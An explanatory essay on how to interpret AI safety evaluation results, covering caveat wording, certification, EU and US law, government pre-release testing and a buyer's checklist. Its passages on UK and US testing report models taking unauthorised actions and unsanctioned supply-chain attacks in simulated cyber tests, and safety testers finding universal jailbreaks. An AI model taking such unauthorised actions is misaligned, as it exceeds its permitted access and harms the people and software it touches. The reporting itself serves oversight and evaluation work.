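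Disclosure can also change how the people who disclose behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. People who knew about the conflict still did not discount the biased advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers who had given a warning felt morally licensed to exaggerate, and they had a strategic reason to do so because they could expect people to discount what they said. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms further.

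A team that has written a frank limitations section may feel free to write a bolder abstract. That would fit ter Riet and colleagues' finding that most medical papers reporting limitations did not temper their conclusions, although their survey can't show why.

The analogy is imperfect because a conflict of interest is a reason to doubt someone's motives, while a limitation is a gap in the evidence. Readers can't easily tell how far to discount advice because of a motive, but they can adjust for a limitation if the authors say which way it shifts the result and by how much. Well-written limitations should therefore backfire less often than disclosed conflicts of interest.

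Researchers also disagree about whether disclosing conflicts of interest helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some laboratory experiments find benefits from disclosure, but argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. People who write system cards mostly believe what they write, so the benefits may not apply to them.

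### Caveats that bury a sound result

Readers can also take caveats too seriously. Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in parts of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust, and did so more when it marked only uncertain passages than when it marked confident ones too. People who saw it also spent less time evaluating the answers.

Even on the most pessimistic assumption about its templates, the invented team's test is good evidence that the model fails on fewer than one in seven blunt English requests. But if the team lists 15 things it didn't test, an official may decide that the test was worthless, and might then rely on a rival company's figure that was published without caveats. Generic caveats, such as "no test can guarantee safety", could also lead an official to dismiss sound evidence.

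Without help, readers may not separate important information about evidence from trivial information. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance, most of them through an automated adviser. Some learned only that the adviser was automated, some that a reliable agency had certified it, and some that a mathematical proof showed it would take their preferences into account. These descriptions made almost no difference to trust, although a proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate.

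Authors should therefore state which caveats could change the conclusion and what remains true despite them. Each caveat can be short, like the plain statements for regulators in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for summarising AI test results. One reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." But summaries can be too short. Some people who tried the *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a summary of an AI system's risks and benefits, found it too simple, and one compliance expert complained that it did not fully explain some of its material.

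### Trying the summary on ten readers

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a benchmark is not reliable for a user who doesn't understand it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a safety benchmark, lists "User does not read disclaimers" as a possible failure, and one of its remedies is to keep improving the display until users can state the limitations. Any team can, with little effort, revise a summary in the same way before publishing it.

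The team should ask readers to say in their own words what the result rules out, and then ask which of several events would surprise them. This is more useful than asking whether a caveat influenced them. In Todkar's survey, people rated the disclaimer's influence almost as high for texts that had no disclaimer (3.12 out of 5) as for texts that had one (3.23 to 3.40).

Suppose the invented team recruits ten officials who brief ministers on technology but know little about AI testing. They read this:

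> A near-final version of our model gave no usable instructions in 520 attempts to get harmful help with blunt English requests. The true failure rate could be as high as 13%, and we did not test jailbreaks.

Six of the ten would be surprised if the model helped someone who reworded a refused request. Their answers to the open question explain why. Four of them thought "blunt" meant "forceful", so they assumed the team had tried the hardest requests. Two others didn't know what a jailbreak was. The team rewrites the summary:

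> We sent a near-final version of our model 520 requests for harmful help, each asked once in plain English, and it gave no usable instructions. This is good evidence that it fails on fewer than one in seven such requests. We did not test reworded requests or requests in other languages, and rewording has worked on other models.

The team shows this version to ten new readers, because the original ten have already thought about the questions.

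| Event | Should it surprise a reader? | Surprised, first version | Surprised, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps half the people who ask plainly in English | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| It helps someone who rewords a refused request | No | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| It helps someone who asks in Portuguese | No | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The top row checks for excessive hedging. If only three readers of the revised version had been surprised by that event, it would have shown that the new caveats obscured the result.

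Ten readers are enough to reveal a common misreading. If 30% of officials would make a particular mistake, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will make it. For a mistake that only 5% would make, the chance is 40%. Six of the ten misread the first version, which gives a 95% interval of 26% to 88% for the share of officials who would misread it. The team should rewrite the summary even if the true share is at the low end of that range.

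Ten readers are too few to show that the rewrite solved the problem. One of the ten made the mistake, which is compatible with a rate as high as 45% among officials. Even if none had, the formula the team used for its 520 prompts would give an upper bound of 26%. The drop from six mistaken readers to one is encouraging, but a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if the two versions were equally clear.

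The readers also know that someone will question them, so they probably read more carefully than a busy official would. Boutron's and Ibrahim's experiments suggest that some may be able to recite the limits without using them to make a decision. The team can check this by asking one more question, such as whether the readers would let a school use the model on this evidence alone, and why.

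## Using evaluation results in regulation and purchasing

An official who understands every limit of the invented team's test still can't tell from it whether a school should use the model. The team set no pass mark for its 520 requests and did not have schools in mind. The official is looking for certification, which is a formal finding by an authorized body that something meets a defined standard. Almost no AI evaluation provides certification, although people often cite evaluations as if they did.

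### What certification needs

The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* contrasts testing AI models with rating a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and a rod that falls outside those limits fails. The same rod can pass for one use and fail for another. People who test AI models check for many known kinds of failure, but they usually have no list of requirements and no way to specify where the model should not be used.

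| What certification needs | A metal rod | The test with 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| A defined standard | It must not bend by more than a stated amount | The team set no limit on harmful replies |
| A defined use | A stated load, time and temperature range | "Public use", which nobody studied |
| A competent and independent body | A laboratory that has proved its skill and gains nothing from a pass | The company that sells the model |
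| Rules for expiry and withdrawal | The rating lapses if the maker changes the alloy | None, and the team didn't test the version on sale |

The essay goes too far when it says that any model released without such a standard is unsafe. As one commenter replied, a rod's strength doesn't depend on whether anyone has written a standard for it. But without a standard, a buyer can't check a seller's claim that the rod is "safe".

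The UK's AISI says it does not certify models. Under its original name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It doesn't guarantee that its feedback is accurate, it takes no responsibility for companies' release decisions, and it is not a regulator. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, which is sensible for a tester, but a certifier has to tell buyers what standard a product met.

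Later that year, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification. It described a result as a snapshot and listed changes that might call for a new test. Some are changes to the product, such as adding a web search tool or extra training for a special purpose. Others happen outside the product, such as an outsider discovering a new way around safeguards. The second kind would be awkward for a certifier, because a model could stop meeting the standard without its developer changing anything.

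A certifier would also need an agreed way to measure. In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power during a test changes its measured ability, so a standard would have to fix that limit. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, use different methods. Two competent bodies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

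The requirement for a defined use may be the hardest to meet, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that safety is not an inherent property that can be evaluated in isolation. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that laboratory tests are valuable but says they "don't provide the full story".

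### What the law makes of a test result

A law can require a good evaluation result before a model is released. It can also treat that result as proof of compliance unless someone shows otherwise (a legal presumption). Most laws on leading AI models do neither and only require developers to inform people.

| Law | What the developer must do | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Complete a conformity assessment before sale | Permits sale; following a harmonised standard also creates a presumption |
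| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Informs the regulator; following the Code of Practice helps to show compliance |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | Informs |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Informs |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Informs |

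The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, come closest to certification. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. European standards bodies write technical standards, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request. If the provider follows one, the authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still prove that it doesn't.

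Under the rules, a certificate from an approved outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body can suspend or withdraw it. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. However, providers of most of the listed high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so an official who reads "assessed under the AI Act" should ask who did the assessment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, partly because the standards were late.

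General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different rules. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce any serious risks, but don't need the Commission's approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

Many of these developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, they can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. This is weaker than a presumption of compliance, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. "We follow the EU Code" therefore describes how a company manages risk. A firm that builds a hiring tool on the company's model would still need to assess the tool.

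In the United States, the main rules come from the states. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the California and New York laws require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a release or demand substantive safeguards. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

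SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The state can prove a violation if a company promised to pause development when a model reached a stated score and then didn't, but not if the company said only that it "may consider" a pause.

In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The value of an audit report will depend on what the auditor checks. An auditor can confirm only that a company ran every test it had promised, and readers could easily take this to mean that the results were good enough.

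### California's ban on misleading safety statements

SB 53 also affects the wording of launch posts. It bars frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

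The ban is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The invented company's claim of "zero harmful responses in testing" would probably fall outside the ban unless readers took it to be about something like weapons. The ban applies to developers, so it doesn't cover the journalist's statement that the model "does not produce harmful content."

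It is less clear how the ban applies to a true statement with an important omission. Suppose a company announces that testers found no universal jailbreak for weapons-related requests, but leaves out that most of the testers attacked a different model. A court might find the announcement misleading even though it is accurate. The company would avoid that argument by stating the limit in the same sentence as the claim.

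A complaint from February 2026 shows what enforcement might involve. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

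A campaign group's allegation is not a legal finding. The argument was mostly about what OpenAI had promised rather than whether the model was dangerous. If OpenAI had defined the condition precisely in its framework, outsiders could have checked whether the test results met it.

### Should verified developers get legal protection?

Some lawmakers want to give test results more legal weight. The best-known proposal is California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Under the bill as first proposed, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters of similar schemes call these bodies "independent verification organisations".

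The strength of the protection depends on how lawmakers draft it. A complete defence would end an injured person's case. A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care would let the case continue, but the injured person would have to overcome the presumption.

Supporters argue that developers would have a reason to accept outside scrutiny that no current law requires. Specialist bodies could also update their standards faster than a legislature can pass laws, and would understand the technology better than most juries. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, whereas now they can't predict what a court will consider reasonable.

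Opponents worry that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, who might compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A mistaken certificate would also unfairly burden people injured by the certified model, who would find it harder to get compensation.

The opponents have the better argument for now, because a legal shield requires confidence that current tests can't provide. If AISI's staff don't think evaluations can serve as certification, a private body with less access to secret information about threats is unlikely to do better. Lawmakers who go ahead anyway should limit the protection to the version, use and type of harm that the certifier examined. If the invented company had a certificate based on its 520 requests, the certificate should not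 protect it in a lawsuit over a jailbreak. A developer that withheld evidence from the certifier should lose the protection altogether.

Governments could also require outside checks without offering anything in return. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for replacing voluntary oversight that developers control with independent, structured assurance before deployment.

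### "Tested by the government"

Officials and companies often mention government testing without saying what the testers found. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's work gives the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". An official statement quoted by Computer Weekly says the same report shows how seriously the UK takes the matter, and then mentions making sure that protections are robust. Both statements are about the government's effort. A reader could easily take them as reassurance about the models, although the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

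"Tested" can also describe very different amounts of work. In 2024 the AI Security Institute outlined three levels of testing. The lightest is automated and takes a few days, plus time for checks and reporting. The most thorough involves experts attacking the model and can take several weeks. The institute's staff warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

In September 2026 people argued about a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved users on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to AISI beforehand. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had said that the model was available only to some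 US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats a claim that no major model had ever been withheld from the institute before launch. That claim seems to conflict with the 2024 Computer Weekly article, which cites Politico reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access they had agreed to.

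The Next Web also collected reactions:

- Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI.
- Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.
- Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more of the same, and thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious".
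- Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less.

These comments are mostly about who should have power over AI companies, but withholding the model from pre-release testing also removed a specific safety check. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) explains that AISI had previously received models at several stages of development, along with early versions of their safeguards, and that Anthropic had changed its defences in response to the findings. Testers can still find problems after a release, but by then people are using the model.

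AISI also had reason to look closely because its recent cyber tests of the previous generation had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. For those tests, AISI had turned on internet access and disabled the usual cyber safeguards, and it said the setup did not reflect commercial use. According to Ticong, Anthropic's own simulations showed severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs for Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations did not predict real-world behaviour. Without AISI's tests, British officials had to rely more on Anthropic for evidence of that improvement, but the lack of tests was not evidence that Mythos 5.1 was more dangerous.

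The Cabinet Office responded that the AI Security Institute (AISI) still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before. This was a fair point about access, but testing a model before release doesn't mean that the model passed. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

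By then, Stan (2026) had given a fuller explanation for the missing tests in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reporting that the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But Ticong had already noted that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 while that model was also restricted to selected US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as releases affected by the request.

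The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a report that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. A buyer who took the missing British tests as a sign that Anthropic was hiding something would have been judging the model by what was largely a foreign policy decision.

An American review would not have settled the matter either, because outsiders can't see the standard. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a presidential order set up a voluntary government preview of certain models, with a classified threshold for inclusion. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported on 10 September that the White House had finished its testing framework in August but not published it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*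 (2026) describes a letter from groups on the left and the right asking for the framework's release. A White House official told CNBC, as republished in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, so a US government review, like testing by AISI, doesn't mean that a model passed.

### What buyers ask for

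US federal agencies are among the largest buyers of software, and their rules require more than a developer's safety results. The main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose April 2025 memo M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If the agency can't see the model's inner workings, it can question the system and observe its answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The agency must also assess the system's likely impact and keep monitoring it.

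A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep checking a system's performance and risks after they buy it. A December 2025 memo on large language models, M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain documents such as a system or model card, the vendor's rules on acceptable use, and a way for users to report bad output. M-26-04 carries out a presidential order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so meeting its requirements does not show that a model is safe in any wider sense.

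The requirement to test the system in realistic conditions is the most useful part for other buyers. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked the same OpenAI model 401 questions from two benchmarks on safety and bias. They used the ChatGPT website and the API (the connection that lets other software use the model), each with web search on and off, and asked every question three times in each condition.

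Encarnación and colleagues found that average scores on the website and the API usually differed by only two or three percentage points, but that turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight points. In one condition, the model did not give the same answer all three times for 21% of the questions. It also often answered a question in one setting that it had refused in another. The study covered one model family and used multiple-choice questions, so the size of these differences may not carry over to other products. But developers usually run benchmarks through the API, so a school whose pupils will use a website with web search can't assume that the published score applies.

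### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A salesperson may offer a buyer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks, and how managers review and correct their work. An outside auditor checks the organisation against the standard. Certificates typically last three years, with yearly checks in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

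This certificate has most of what AI evaluations lack, including a published standard, an outside body and an expiry date. But it covers a management system, not a model's behaviour. An auditor could confirm that the invented company always follows its procedure for testing models before release, even if that procedure consists of sending 520 blunt requests. The certificate would also stay valid if the next version of the model were much worse.

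A buyer can still give the certificate some weight, because a company that keeps records and assigns responsibility is more likely to notice a problem and fix it. But it would be a mistake to enter "ISO certified" on a purchasing form as the answer to whether the product is safe.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City required independent audits of some hiring software before any state required them of AI developers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

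The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law defines the use it covers, requires an independent auditor and sets an expiry date for the audit, but it doesn't set a pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break other laws on discrimination. The auditor may therefore have found substantial bias in a tool described as "independently audited for bias".

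For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide that their tools fall outside it. An employer that published no audit might not use such a tool, or might have withheld an audit with embarrassing results after its lawyer found a reason not to publish it.

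Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The published reports may also make the tools look better than they generally are, since employers with poor ratios have more reason not to publish. Voluntary testing of AI models has the same weakness. To learn how common a problem is, a regulator needs to know which companies were required to publish and which of those did not.

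### The case for deciding on imperfect evidence

Officials could object that this advice is impractical. They have to decide whether a school can use a chatbot next term, and a proper standard might take years. Refusing every model without certification would ban nearly all of them, including many that do more good than harm. If officials wait for a standard, teachers and pupils will use whatever is available in the meantime.

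Test results are still useful without a standard. A commenter on the metal-rod essay pointed out that people can recognise some kinds of danger without a formal definition, so a serious attempt to provoke dangerous behaviour that fails is still evidence of safety. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point in IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, saying that evaluations are worth investing in but should be one tool among several, backed by law.

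The official can use a weak result by making a limited decision. Suppose the school expects pupils to type about 30 blunt requests for harmful help in a term. On the most pessimistic assumption about the invented team's templates, up to 13% of them, or about four, could get usable instructions. If the 520 test requests were independent, the expected number would be at most about 0.2. Neither estimate covers pupils who reword their requests, and both assume that the school's version of the model behaves like the one the team tested. The school or the government still has to decide whether four is too many.

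If the answer is "too many without supervision", the official might approve the model for one term, in classrooms with a teacher present, and have someone review the logs each week. If the school wanted to let the model change pupils' records, the same evidence would be far from sufficient, because the team didn't test anything like that and mistakes would be harder to undo.

Monitoring matters because even thorough testing before release misses problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only when Anthropic's staff were using it under observation. The institute, an American think tank, concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control.

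### A checklist for buyers and officials

1. **What are we deciding?** Write down who will use the system, for what, and which failures would be unacceptable. Do this before reading the vendor's results, so that they don't set the standard.
2. **Did the testers use the product we would get?** Check the version, the safeguards, the tools and whether people used a website or an API.
3. **What counted as a pass, and who chose it?** If nobody set a pass mark before the test, treat the result as information and choose your own.
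4. **How bad could the true rate be?** Ask for the number of trials and failures and the upper bound, then work out how many failures that would mean for your users.
5. **Who did the testing?** Find out who paid, what the testers could see, and whether the company could change or block their report.
6. **What does the certificate cover?** It may be about the company's management, its paperwork or the product. Ask for the scope, the issuing body and the expiry date.
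7. **What did the government testers find?** "Tested by" is not a result. Ask for the findings in the testers' own words, including any partial successes by attackers.
8. **What does the law add?** Ask whether the legal document permits the sale, creates a presumption or only discloses information, and whether the company assessed itself.
9. **Have we tried it ourselves?** Send it typical requests in the way your staff or pupils will, several times each, and include some reworded ones.
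10. **When does our approval end?** Set a date, and name the changes that would end it sooner, such as a new model version, a new tool or a newly published jailbreak.
11. **Who will notice a failure, and what can they do?** Name the person who checks the logs and make sure the contract lets you switch the system off.
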